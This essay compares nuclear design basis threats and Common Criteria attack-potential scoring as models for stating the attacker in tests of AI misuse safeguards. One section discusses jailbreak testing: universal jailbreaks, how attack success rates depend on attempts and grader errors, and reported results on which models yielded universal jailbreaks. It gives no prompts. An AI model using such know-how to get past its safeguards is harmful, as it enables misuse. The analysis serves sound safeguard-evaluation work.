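# Design basis threats and Common Criteria attack potential as precedents for AI adversary models

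## Why security tests need a stated attacker

An adversary specification is a written description of the attacker that a protection must withstand, or of the effort that defeating it must require. Without one, the result of a security test is hard to interpret, because readers cannot tell whom the system is secure against. Nuclear regulators have written such specifications since the 1970s, and the government agencies behind the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, have written them since the 1990s. Companies that release AI models now face a similar problem with the safeguards meant to stop people from using a model to build a weapon or break into computers. Researchers attack those safeguards and publish how often they succeeded, but often say little about the resources the attacks took.

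The nuclear rules and the Common Criteria were not written for language models, so they apply to AI only by analogy, and some parts may not apply at all.

### A lock with 5,026 combinations

The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual for laboratories that test products under Common Criteria, includes a worked example that shows how much a security test depends on the attacker. Users log in at a terminal by typing a pass number of four to six digits. The number cannot repeat a digit or be a run of consecutive digits, up or down. The evaluators assume the worst case, a user who picks only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeated digit, and excluding the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026.

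The terminal locks for an hour after a sixth wrong entry, but the count resets after five minutes, so a patient attacker can type five guesses, wait, and repeat, making 60 guesses an hour. On average, the attacker finds the right number halfway through the list, after 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours.

Whether the lock is secure depends on the attacker's time, access and number of helpers. It nearly always holds against a visitor who gets ten minutes alone at the terminal, since ten guesses among 5,026 possible numbers succeed about 0.2% of the time. A cleaner who spends an hour a night at it will have tried every number after 84 nights, unless the user changes the number. The lockout also seems to apply to the terminal and not to the user's account. If so, ten people at ten terminals could get through the average search in a little over four hours. The owner would therefore learn very little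 from a tester who tried for ten minutes and accurately reported that the lock held.

By the methodology's own assessment, a layman with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge can defeat the mechanism within days, because nobody controls who uses the terminals or for how long. A product with this mechanism would fail at every level the standard offers.

A passing result needs to be interpreted just as carefully. The introduction to the 2022 edition of Common Criteria cautions buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only relative to the security properties examined and the methods used. The standard's requirement for vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, has five levels. According to guidance from FMV, the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration, a pass at level 2 covers resistance to attackers with "Basic" attack potential, the lowest category. Evaluators at that level do not consider attacks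 that would need "Moderate" potential or more, so a certificate can be correct even if such an attack defeats the product the day after certification.

### The two precedents

A design basis threat (DBT) is the set of attacker capabilities, chosen by a state authority, that a nuclear operator's security must be able to defeat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies DBTs to commercial power reactors and to the fuel plants that hold the most sensitive nuclear material. One covers sabotage that could release radiation, and the other covers theft of material. Both have been in federal regulations since 1979, and the current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, includes trained attackers with automatic weapons and help from an insider. *Why a Design Basis Threat?* (1988), by the NRC's Robert Burnett, explains that the Commission had concluded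 that nuclear sites needed physical protection but knew of no credible threat to design it against. The Commission still wanted an appropriate and consistent level of security at every power plant, so it wrote down a hypothetical attacker, and each operator now has to work out how to defeat that attacker at its own site.

The United States, Canada and several European countries each had their own rules for judging whether a computer product was secure. The Common Criteria Project, a joint effort of agencies in Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, merged these rules and published the first version of the Common Criteria in January 1996. By 2022 agencies from twelve countries had contributed to the standard, which is also published as ISO/IEC 15408. The newest edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*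 (2026), mostly revises terminology and corrects mistakes. A manufacturer submits all or part of a product, which the standard calls the target of evaluation (TOE). Evaluators examine it against a common set of requirements, so that a buyer can compare one firewall or smartcard with another.

Attack potential is the Common Criteria's measure of the effort needed to attack the product being evaluated. Evaluators score five factors: how long the attack takes, how expert the attacker must be, how much the attacker must know about the product, how much access the attack requires, and what equipment it requires. The method is still in use. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how to apply it to one class of hardware.

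### Fixing the attacker or measuring the effort

Under a design basis threat (DBT), the regulator first specifies who the attackers are and what they carry. The operator then builds a defence, which is tested on whether it defeats those attackers. Common Criteria evaluators start with the attacks instead. They look for ways to break the product, work out the least effort each successful attack would take, and compare the lowest of these with the level of resistance the manufacturer has claimed. The product fails if even one attack succeeds below that level, however many others it withstood.

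Under the DBT approach, the owner of the pass-number lock might specify a lone visitor with ten minutes at the terminal, and the lock would pass, but it would fail if the owner specified the night cleaner instead. Neither result shows the margin, because the test records only whether the specified attacker gets in. An evaluator using the Common Criteria approach would not need to choose between the visitor and the cleaner. The evaluator would score the easiest attack, which takes a layman a couple of days, and the owner could see from the score how far the lock falls short of whatever level the system needs.

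The attacker in a design basis threat has every listed attribute at once, so an operator cannot excuse a weakness against explosives by pointing to a strong defence against insiders. An attack potential score, by contrast, can obscure differences between attackers. According to the methodology, its factors can partly substitute for one another, since expertise or better equipment may save time. In the methodology's example table, an attack that takes a layman two months gets the same score as one that takes an expert a week, other things being equal. A company that fears organised criminals might care far more about the second attack, but it could not tell from the total alone which of the two it had.

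The methods also fail in different ways. A DBT depends on the authority's choice of attacker, and passing doesn't show whether a facility could stop a team slightly larger or better armed than the one specified. With an attack potential score, the risk is that the evaluators miss an attack easier than any they found, which makes the product look stronger than it is.

The two approaches overlap, though. Somebody still has to choose the level of attack potential that a product must resist under Common Criteria, and that choice is a judgement about likely attackers. The methodology even allows a security specification to describe them factor by factor, for instance as experts in the technology with access to specialised equipment. Such a description is more or less a small DBT. The reporting still differs, since a Common Criteria evaluator has to put a figure on the effort behind each successful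 attack that requires one.

Both methods address what happens if an attacker of a given strength attacks, not how likely an attack is. According to Burnett, the NRC wrote its first DBT when there was no credible threat. The Common Criteria methodology concludes that, except at the extremes, it is difficult to infer the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation.

### Misuse safeguards and what a success rate leaves out

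Misuse safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from an AI model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model returns, monitor use, and ban accounts. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A jailbreak that works for a single question may be of limited use to someone with a long project and many questions. This is one reason to pay most attention to universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. The exact threshold for "most" is a convention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a round of tests by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the domains tested.

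Researchers usually report such tests as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained the forbidden help. On its own, this figure has much the same problem as the ten-minute test of the lock. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows this with a small calculation. Suppose each attempt at a given request has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then 1 − 0.99^K, which is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400. All three are correct success rates for the same safeguard, and they differ only because the number of attempts differs.

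The number of attempts matters even more because some safeguards work by limiting it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, banning an account after a few suspicious requests doesn't change that chance, but it may leave an ordinary user with five attempts instead of 400. Someone with a hundred accounts gets most of those attempts back. A test that tries each attack only once, or runs from an account exempt from bans, would not show the effect of the ban or of the extra accounts.

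More attempts also create more chances for grading errors. In many tests, an automatic grader decides whether a reply counts as harmful. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the same formula gives a 60% chance of at least one false success in 90 attempts against a safeguard that never failed. Grading errors can therefore account for part of the rise in the success rate as attempts increase.

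Standard benchmarks fix the harmful requests and the grader, which makes results easier to compare, but *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that this does not equalise the resources behind the attacks. Many evaluations run each attack with its original search settings, so one method may query the model far more often than another before their success rates are compared. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a narrower problem, how results vary within one family of attacks when only the settings change. It concludes that a single success rate is incomplete rather than wrong, which seems about right for the measure as a whole.

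The missing details closely resemble the factors in attack potential, though none of these critiques rests on the Common Criteria. A 5% success rate might come from a hobbyist who spent an afternoon pasting in prompts from a public forum, or from a paid team that spent months on the problem and knew how the filters worked. The safeguard is seriously inadequate in the first case, but in the second it may be working well and may stop nearly everyone who would ever try.

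Timm and colleagues tested the same models against two kinds of attacker. In July 2026 they built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known components at random, and another 500 with experts choosing the combinations. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks (about 6%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. Reporting only the random search would have made both models look much more secure, though even that search showed that universal jailbreaks were easy to find.

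The same tests found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by either route, but this result also depends on the attacker tested. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt step by step to the model's replies, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. The result is therefore good evidence that the models resist people who rely on widely accessible, fixed methods, but much weaker evidence that they resist a skilled group with time to experiment. Timm and colleagues say that it does not guarantee security. They also do not try to settle how strong an attacker a model should withstand, which they call a complex question because attackers vary and look for the weakest link, and because someone whom one model refuses can try another. Their published standard is a minimum that every frontier model should meet.

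## What a design basis threat contains and how it is derived

A nuclear operator cannot design its defences until someone decides how strong an attacker they must stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out a method for deciding this in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), a non-binding guide for governments. The guide builds on INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, the agency's 2011 recommendations on protecting nuclear material, which advise each state to base its security requirements on a threat assessment or a design basis threat (DBT). The agency gives the same advice for other radioactive material, according to its web page *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*.

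The NRC follows broadly the same steps, though it departs from the IAEA's advice in a few places.

### From intelligence to a list of attackers

To derive a design basis threat, a government first collects information about real attackers from intelligence agencies, police, customs, the armed forces, Interpol, public sources and operators. The IAEA advises governments to look also at attacks on other kinds of critical infrastructure, and to consider capabilities that attackers could credibly have but have never shown. It warns that a security system designed only for known threats might not work against future ones.

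Analysts then judge how credible each piece of information is, based on the source's honesty and technical expertise. An honest informant who knows nothing about explosives could still be badly wrong about a bomb. For each adversary that remains, the analysts record what they know under 20 headings, including motive, willingness to die, numbers, weapons, explosives, transport, funding, computer skills, knowledge of the target and possible help from insiders. They do not write attack plans at this stage.

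To screen the adversaries, the authority first identifies the targets where theft or sabotage could have radiological consequences that the state considers unacceptable. It asks whether each adversary could cause such consequences, and then whether that adversary has the motive or intention to do so. The authority can remove an adversary that fails either test, but the IAEA urges caution about removing a highly capable group just because it seems uninterested. The authority should record why it removed each adversary, so that it can reconsider if new information arrives.

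Analysts are not allowed to remove an adversary from the DBT because a site's existing security would stop it. If they left out truck bombs because a plant already had a barrier against them, the operator would have no obligation to defend against truck bombs and could remove the barrier.

### From attackers to attributes

The authority sorts the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and gives each type a set of attributes. A single real adversary must plausibly be able to have all the attributes in a set. Combining the numbers of the largest group, the weapons of the best-armed and the insider of the best-connected would produce an attacker who resembles none of them. The NRC describes its DBT as a composite of adversary features. Outsiders cannot check how realistic the combination is because the details are restricted.

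The attributes so far rest on intelligence, but the authority then adjusts them for policy reasons. It may assume a stronger attacker to allow for gaps in the intelligence, or to keep operators' defences adequate as threats change. It may assume a weaker one after weighing the cost of protection against the benefits, and against what society spends on protecting chemicals, explosives or biological agents that could do similar harm. It may also consider public confidence and the concerns of neighbouring states. Two governments with the same intelligence could therefore follow the method properly and reach different DBTs.

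The IAEA's method then allows the authority to tailor the attributes to a particular site, for example to reflect its location or a local threat. The NRC doesn't do this. When a member of the public argued that each plant needed its own DBT, the agency answered that comparable facilities should face the same one, and that differences between sites belong in their security plans. A uniform DBT has the advantage, as the IAEA itself notes in its leaflet *Design Basis Threat*, of giving every facility in a country a consistent basis for its requirements.

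Other agencies and affected parties comment on the draft, and the lead authority makes the final decision. The IAEA's guide includes a blank template for the design basis threat, with one column for an armed adversary and one for an unarmed one. The state fills in the number of attackers, whether their funding is low or high, whether they are willing to kill or to die, and what weapons and tools they carry. A separate part covers computer skills, malware and the ability to tamper with the supply chain.

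The regulator issues the finished DBT to the operators. Each operator works with the regulator to turn it into attack scenarios, which specify the attackers' likely route, how long each barrier would delay them and how likely the sensors are to detect them. Suppose the attackers need six minutes after the first alarm to reach a vital pump, and the guards need eight. The operator would have to slow the attackers down, detect them earlier or move the guards closer. The operator writes the resulting design into a security plan and can operate once the regulator has approved it.

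The IAEA suggests reviewing the design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, and again after a serious attack anywhere or a major change at a facility. Because a full review takes time, it also recommends that the state define several levels of heightened threat in advance, each with additional measures that operators put in place when the level rises.

Reviews of a DBT often leave it unchanged. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff reviewed the threat twice a year but that the agency had revised the DBT for power plants only twice since the late 1970s. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the truck bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993, and made broader changes in April 2003 in response to the September 11 attacks.

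### The lighter alternative

For less dangerous material, a state can write a representative threat statement instead. The authority goes through similar steps with less rigour, perhaps with fewer agencies, and does not tailor the result to a site.

The larger difference is who uses the document. An operator uses a DBT to design its own defences, whereas a regulator uses a representative threat statement to decide on the defences itself and list them as required measures. Operators then follow the list without seeing any threat information.

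A DBT demands more money and skill from both the regulator and the operator than a list of required measures does, but it lets the operator fit its defences to the site. The IAEA considers that it can also give greater assurance that those defences are sufficient. A list is presumably easier to follow and to inspect, but an operator can comply with every item and still not know what sort of attacker the measures are meant to stop.

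The agency recommends that states consider a DBT for theft of the most sensitive nuclear material and for sabotage that could cause a large release of radiation. It would also consider this more demanding method for lesser targets if a group is known to want to attack, if a highly capable group has unclear intentions, or if the intelligence is too poor to rely on.

The NRC's approach to American research reactors is similar to the lighter approach, although the NRC does not use the IAEA's term. These reactors do not have to defend against either of the NRC's DBTs. They follow separate protection rules, on the grounds that most of them hold little nuclear material, in forms that are hard to handle or disperse.

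### The attacker in the American rule

In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC rewrote its public description of the attacker in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The regulation turned the main features of the NRC's 2003 orders into general requirements. The table compares the old and new versions for sabotage.

| Attribute | Before 2007 | 2007 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "Several persons" | A force that can attack as one group, as several groups, as groups and individuals together, or as separate individuals |
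| Commitment | Well trained and dedicated | The same, and willing to kill or be killed |
| Knowledge of the site | Not stated | Enough to identify the equipment or locations that matter |
| Weapons | Up to and including hand-held automatic weapons, with silencers and long-range accuracy | Suitable weapons, including those |
| Carried equipment | Explosives and incapacitating agents | Unchanged |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
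| Inside help | May include one knowledgeable person, active, passive or both | Knowledgeable help, active, passive or both, with no number given |
| Land vehicle bomb | Four-wheel-drive vehicle only | Any land vehicle, possibly combined with an assault |
| Waterborne bomb | None | Included, possibly combined with an assault |
| Cyber attack | None | Included |

Some of these changes were smaller than they look. The NRC says that it had assumed since its first DBTs that attackers were willing to die, so the new wording only made this explicit. In 2002, it had also told plants to deal with weaknesses in their computers, five years before it added cyber attack to the rule.

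The change to the modes of attack has more practical effect. A plant must now be able to defeat both a single concentrated group and several groups that enter at different points. The earlier draft had referred to "one or more teams", and critics objected that an operator could read this as permission to choose which to prepare for. Plants need to prepare for both because attackers may sometimes do better by sending everyone against one weak point than by splitting up.

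Other changes removed limits. Changing "up to and including" automatic weapons to "including" allows for heavier weapons, and removing "individual" from the passage on inside help allows for more than one insider.

### Sabotage and theft

Power reactors generally have to defend only against the NRC's sabotage DBT, because their spent fuel is too large, hot and radioactive to attract thieves. Fuel plants with the most sensitive material also have to defend against the theft DBT.

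A saboteur only has to reach the right equipment and damage it, and doesn't need to survive, whereas a thief has to get out with the material. Before 2007, the public description of the theft threat accordingly included a small group that could split into two or more teams, and a conspiracy among insiders, who might bring in substitute material or false documents. The sabotage description included neither the ability to split up nor the conspiracy.

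The 2007 rule made the two public descriptions almost identical. The NRC says that differences remain in its restricted guidance but does not disclose them.

The boundary between the two is not always clear. In 2005 the NRC allowed the Catawba power plant to test four fuel assemblies that contained plutonium, so the theft DBT technically applied at a reactor, but its staff exempted the plant from several of the usual protection requirements. Plutonium made up less than 6% of the fuel by weight, and each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, so a thief would have needed a large quantity of fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough for a weapon.

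### Public rule, restricted numbers

The public rule omits the number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bombs, so nobody could build a defence from it alone. The NRC puts these details in adversary characteristics documents, which it shows only to people with clearance who need them for their work. It can revise these documents without amending the rule, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the public text. The looser 2007 wording therefore gives the NRC more freedom to strengthen the assumed attacker without a new round of public comment.

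Some members of the public objected to this arrangement as secret rulemaking. Industry representatives also objected, and wanted the restricted documents formally incorporated into the rule so that operators would have a say when the details changed. The NRC replied that the documents were guidance with no legal force of their own, and that incorporating them might expose them to disclosure. It also said that people could comment on how many attackers a plant should have to defend against without knowing the current figure. That is partly true, but someone who asks for a dozen attackers cannot tell whether the NRC already requires more than that or far fewer.

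### How NRC staff screen a new capability

The NRC relies on other agencies for intelligence. Its threat assessment staff review this intelligence and decide whether to recommend adding any new capability, such as a weapon or a tactic, to the DBT. In 1999 they began developing a screening tool to make these recommendations more consistent, and they used it for the 2003 revision.

According to the GAO, the staff first exclude capabilities that are already in the DBT and those that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. They then examine the remaining ones more closely:

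- **Who has shown it.** A capability counts for more if an international group, or one active in the United States, has used it than if only groups confined to other countries have.
- **Where.** The staff consider whether it appeared in a stable country or in one with an insurgency or civil war, where attackers find it easier to organise and stay hidden.
- **How often, and how easy it is to get.** This includes whether it is for sale on the open or black market.
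- **Against what, and why.** An attack on a well-guarded site is a better guide than one on a lightly guarded place such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels seized in October 2002.

NRC staff may ask intelligence agencies for more information before making a recommendation. The five commissioners decide what the design basis threat includes, and in 2003 they left out two weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use.

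The tool makes the staff's reasoning easier to follow, but it does not appear to be a formula. GAO's public account gives no weights for the factors, which can conflict. For example, a weapon might be common in foreign civil wars and cheap on the black market but never have appeared in North America. The staff would then have to judge which facts mattered most.

### How many attackers

To choose the size of the attacking force, the NRC statistically analyzed hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years. It compared the group sizes with those in its earlier studies to look for long-term trends, and it kept the few very large attacks in the data. It also looked separately at the small number of attacks on protected facilities and at terrorists' training manuals on armed assault.

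A design basis threat depends partly on what counts as one attack. Nineteen hijackers took part in the September 11 attacks, and several commenters argued that a plant should have to defend against a similar number. The NRC pointed out that the US government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, although the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams.

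Suppose, for example, that the data contain 20 attacks, each by four people. If September 11 is counted as one attack by 19 people, the largest group becomes 19 and the average rises from 4 to about 4.7. If it is counted as four attacks by teams of about five, the largest group is only five and the average is about 4.1. The choice therefore matters much more to a regulator who bases the DBT on the largest group than to one who uses the average.

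NRC staff told the GAO that the number of attackers they chose falls within the size range of most known terrorist cells worldwide. They rejected a larger force because a bigger cell would be more likely to be discovered before attacking. They also concluded that several cells like those of September 11 would not necessarily all attack the same plant.

The statistics inform this choice but give only a range, and neither the GAO's public report nor the rule reveals where in that range the NRC set its figure. The argument about discovery also makes the DBT depend on how well the police and intelligence services find large cells. If they became worse at it, the case for leaving such cells out would weaken even if the terrorists had not changed. Intelligence and law enforcement officials gave GAO no evidence that the NRC's figure was wrong, but they stressed how uncertain the size of a future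 attack is.

### How large a bomb

The staff also based their recommended vehicle bomb size on an analysis of past attacks. The largest vehicle bomb used in the United States, at the federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT, or about 2.2 tonnes. One of the largest anywhere destroyed part of a US military residence in Saudi Arabia in 1996. The staff considered a range of sizes and, after comments from the nuclear industry and others, dropped a larger size in favor of the one they recommended. The commissioners accepted the recommendation.

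The bomb size is restricted, so Oklahoma City shows the kind of evidence the staff used but not necessarily the size they chose. As with the attackers, they had to decide which cases were relevant. American bombings alone would give a regulator a clear historical maximum, but a regulator who included foreign bombings would also have to decide whether terrorists could build and move the largest of those bombs in the United States without being caught.

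The staff based the explosives in the DBT only partly on past attacks. For the waterborne bomb, they also considered how much the boats found near nuclear plants could carry and what the bomb would do to the cooling water intake structure. They recommended a size that was enough to damage that structure significantly, and a larger bomb would have added little. At least for that target, the expected damage is a firmer basis for choosing a size than the largest bomb used in the past, because it does not depend on what terrorists happen to have done before.

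The staff used professional experience to set a limit on the weight each attacker can carry. People with security backgrounds judged how much equipment attackers would carry before it slowed them too much, considering that a fairly small amount of explosive can do great damage.

### Attacks beyond the design basis

The NRC says its DBTs are not meant to represent the worst case. People can imagine an unlimited number of attacks, so no plant could show that it was ready for all of them. The staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and other federal agencies review the result. This approach covers more than past attacks, but it could still miss a tactic that nobody has detected yet.

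The defenders' capabilities also limit the DBT. The NRC defines the DBT as the largest threat that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. Guards at American plants generally have only weapons that civilians can obtain, and the NRC thought it unreasonable to require them to stop an attack that only military weapons could stop. This is its main reason for leaving air attacks out of the DBT. The NRC acknowledges that the DBT could rise if private guards gained better means of defence, so the specified attacker could become stronger even if real attackers did not.

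The IAEA explicitly allows governments to consider cost when they set a DBT. The NRC says that American law forbids it to consider cost in deciding what level of protection is adequate, though it may compare the costs of different ways of complying when it writes the detailed guidance. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice because the detailed guidance, which is restricted, also contains the numbers.

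For attackers who exceed the DBT, the IAEA recommends that the state set a threshold of capability above which it takes primary responsibility and the operator supports it. Several commenters asked the NRC for such a boundary, but it refused, calling a fixed line neither possible nor desirable. The NRC expects the guards to keep fighting a stronger force, though less effectively, while local, state and federal agencies come to help. A fixed line might encourage operators to stop planning at that point, but without one an operator and the government could each assume that the other was prepared for a particular attack. Joint planning is supposed to prevent this, and by December 2005 the Department of Homeland Security had completed reviews at 14 plant sites, looking mainly at security outside the fence.

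A rule in force since 1967 complicates the division of responsibility by exempting operators from protecting their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States. The NRC's predecessor wrote it with Cuba in mind. The NRC decides whether an attack is beyond the DBT based on the attackers' capability rather than this exemption, regardless of who they are or who sent them.

Plants also prepare for damage without specifying who might cause it. In February 2002 the NRC ordered them to plan how to use equipment they already had or could readily get to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool after losing a large part of the site to fire or explosion. Inspections over the next two years found that the plans varied considerably, so the agency issued more guidance and inspected every plant again in 2005. These measures can limit the harm from an attack outside the DBT, though they do nothing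 to keep attackers out.

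## Disputes over which attackers nuclear plants must defeat

Most arguments about the American DBT have concerned its upper limit, meaning which attackers are too strong for a private company to have to stop. The nuclear industry has generally wanted to lower that limit, while citizen groups have wanted to raise it. The oldest part of the dispute began about a decade before the NRC had a DBT.

### Enemies of the United States

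The 1967 exclusion covers any enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or some other person. The case behind it, as NRC officials described it to GAO, was a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The exclusion is easy to justify in that case, since no electricity company could fight off another country's armed forces.

The phrase "some other person" could be read to cover al Qaeda. By 2003 the group was plainly an enemy of the United States in the ordinary sense, and it had considered nuclear plants as targets in its original plan for the September 11 attacks. On that reading, operators would not have had to defend against the group that had prompted the NRC to revise the DBT. The NRC did not apply the exclusion that way, and instead justified the limits of the new DBT by what a private security force can reasonably face.

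The industry kept using the exclusion, but applied it to the attackers' weapons rather than their identity. In 2003, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents nuclear companies, argued that certain weapons in the NRC's draft, and the size of its vehicle bomb, were typical of an enemy of the United States. The argument has some merit for a weapon that only armies own, because its use suggests an army or a government sponsor. It is much weaker for a weapon that terrorists already have.

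The commissioners asked the NRC's lawyers to submit for approval a paper on how to decide whether a capability belongs to an enemy of the United States. The lawyers wrote an analysis but told GAO that it was not a paper for the commissioners to approve. The commission adopted the 2003 DBT without any explicit test for this.

### The vehicle bomb

The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the design basis threat after two incidents in 1993, the World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant. In effect, it combined the weapon from the bombing with the target of the intrusion.

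Ten years later the dispute was about the size of the vehicle bomb. NEI objected that a bomb as large as the one in the NRC's draft was improbable, that the authorities would probably detect it on the way, and that some sites did not have enough land to put barriers at the necessary distance. NRC staff reduced the bomb to the size NEI had proposed, reasoning that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft and that including one would be neither reasonable nor practical. Officials at both the NRC and the Department of Energy told GAO that most terrorist vehicle bombs had been smaller than even the reduced bomb.

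The argument about land differs from the other two because the size of a plant's grounds is unrelated to what terrorists can do. One commissioner voted to require protection against the larger bomb and suggested exempting cramped sites, which would have had to protect against a smaller one. This would have kept the DBT closer to the staff's original view of the threat and shown which plants fell short of it. The majority chose a uniform limit instead, so even plants with plenty of land did not have to prepare for the larger bomb.

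### How the 2003 threat changed before the vote

NRC threat assessment staff sent their draft to nuclear companies, NEI, other federal agencies and affected states in January 2003, and gave the commissioners their final recommendations in April. The GAO audit traced how the draft changed between January and April.

| Adversary characteristic | NEI's objection | Staff recommendation in April | Commissioners' decision |
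|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Improbable, detectable and too large for some sites | The smaller size that NEI had proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Too expensive to defend against, or typical of an enemy of the United States | Fewer weapons than in the draft | Two more removed |
| Active, violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but plants can reduce the likelihood by monitoring staff |
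| Weight each attacker carries | None reported | A limit that reflects the need for speed | A lower limit |

According to NEI, one of the weapons would have made the bullet-resistant shielding at nuclear plants obsolete. NEI estimated that defending against another would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially, then up to $2 million a year. Across all 65 sites, that is $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year. For comparison, NEI put the industry's total spending on security improvements since September 2001 at over $1.2 billion. The industry had an obvious interest in high estimates, but the sums are not trivial even if the estimates are 50% too high.

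NRC staff dropped a number of the weapons that NEI opposed. They said attackers had rarely used some in armed assaults, and terrorists had seldom used others, though these were widely available and used by violent criminals in the United States. Staff kept another weapon that NEI opposed, which the NRC's analysis described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s.

The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other. The staff's evidence for both was fairly strong. Investigators had found one in weapons caches in the United States, though nobody had used it there, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commission gave no reason for the removals in its summary of the changes. In the written comments on their votes, one commissioner said the weapons were representative of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their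 use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to assess whether a private force could reasonably defend against them. A third would have kept both, and told GAO that he supported keeping one of them because he thought plants could afford the defence.

NEI had less success on insiders. It estimated that defending against an active, violent insider would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for staff. The NRC kept this insider in the design basis threat, but added that a plant could reduce the likelihood of such an insider through background checks, drug and alcohol testing, psychological evaluations and regular reviews by supervisors.

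GAO called the process generally logical and well defined, but criticised two parts of it. The same staff had assessed the intelligence and collected the industry's comments at the same time, which made it look as though the industry's view of what was feasible had influenced the threat assessment. The commissioners had also decided, without explicit criteria, what a private security force could reasonably face. GAO accepted that this judgement was theirs to make, but objected that nobody could review it.

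The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of whether the defences were reasonable, not solely from the industry's objections. It said that it normally does the intelligence work first, but that in 2003 it had deliberately done the two tasks together to respond faster to the increased threat.

The evidence doesn't settle how much influence the industry had. The staff's final bomb size was exactly what NEI wanted, which invites suspicion, but the staff also kept an insider and a weapon that NEI opposed, and they had reasons for dropping other weapons. The NRC could have answered the suspicion more easily if the staff had finished and recorded their threat assessment before hearing from the industry. Readers could then have seen which changes came from new intelligence and which were concessions to cost or practicality.

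GAO therefore recommended that an office other than the threat assessment section collect the industry's comments. The NRC did not formally agree or disagree, but its officials said they had changed the process so that they would complete the initial intelligence analysis before dealing with outside parties. This change is consistent with the main point of the recommendation, though it may not include having a separate office collect the comments.

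GAO also recommended written criteria, including the factors that make a defence unreasonable for a private force and how the commissioners would weigh them. NRC officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and said the voting records explained the decisions well enough. Those records gave at least two different reasons for removing the same weapons, so they offered the industry and the staff little guidance on how the commissioners would decide about the next weapon. The 2007 rule kept the same standard, and the NRC's point about the weapons that guards can legally obtain falls far short of the weighted factors GAO wanted.

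Cost is the most awkward of the possible criteria because the NRC holds that it may not weigh cost in deciding what protection is adequate. Yet in 2003 it asked the industry what defending against each capability would cost, gave the commissioners a summary of the answers, and told its staff to study the cost of defending against one of the rejected weapons. The NRC could argue that it needed the figures only to plan how plants would comply, but without written criteria it is difficult to show that the figures had no effect on the choice of attacker.

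The commissioners also endorsed a legal limit on what guards have to do. A plant has to stop attackers from destroying or disabling the equipment that prevents a release of radiation, but it does not have to "defeat" them, since this might require offensive tactics that the law denies to private guards.

### Twelve factors and the aircraft question

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the DBT through a public rulemaking and to consider twelve factors. Some concerned who might attack and how: the events of September 11, suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, help from several employees, expert knowledge of the plant, large explosives and modern weapons, and threats from water and air. The others were cyber and biochemical threats, long-lasting fires, attacks on spent fuel shipments, theft of nuclear material, and the adequacy of plans to protect the public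 after an attack.

The NRC held that it had to consider each factor but did not have to put any of them in the rule. The rule includes several of them but leaves out attack from the air, although about 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed rule called for barriers against aircraft.

The idea had come from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizen group that petitioned the NRC in July 2004 for a DBT that covered the capabilities shown on September 11 with a margin of safety. The group also wanted plants to build shields it called "beamhenges", which it said would allow the plants to withstand a jumbo jet. The NRC granted part of the petition but did not require the shields.

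Commenters who wanted plants to face 19 attackers were also unsuccessful. The 2007 rule already allows for several coordinated groups at one plant, so it probably matters little whether September 11 was one attack or four. It matters more whether 19 attackers would all choose the same plant, and the staff had concluded that they would not necessarily.

The NRC gave several reasons for leaving out air attack. In 2003 the commissioners assigned defence against an airborne attack mainly to the federal government, with help from state and local police. When the NRC published the proposed rule in 2005, it said that stronger security at airports and on airliners was the best protection. Plants must still take readily available measures to limit the damage if an aircraft hits. The staff had separately recommended against including attackers who enter a plant by air, because terrorists had rarely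 used that tactic against fixed sites. That reason does not apply to deliberate crashes, which terrorists had carried out against fixed sites on September 11.

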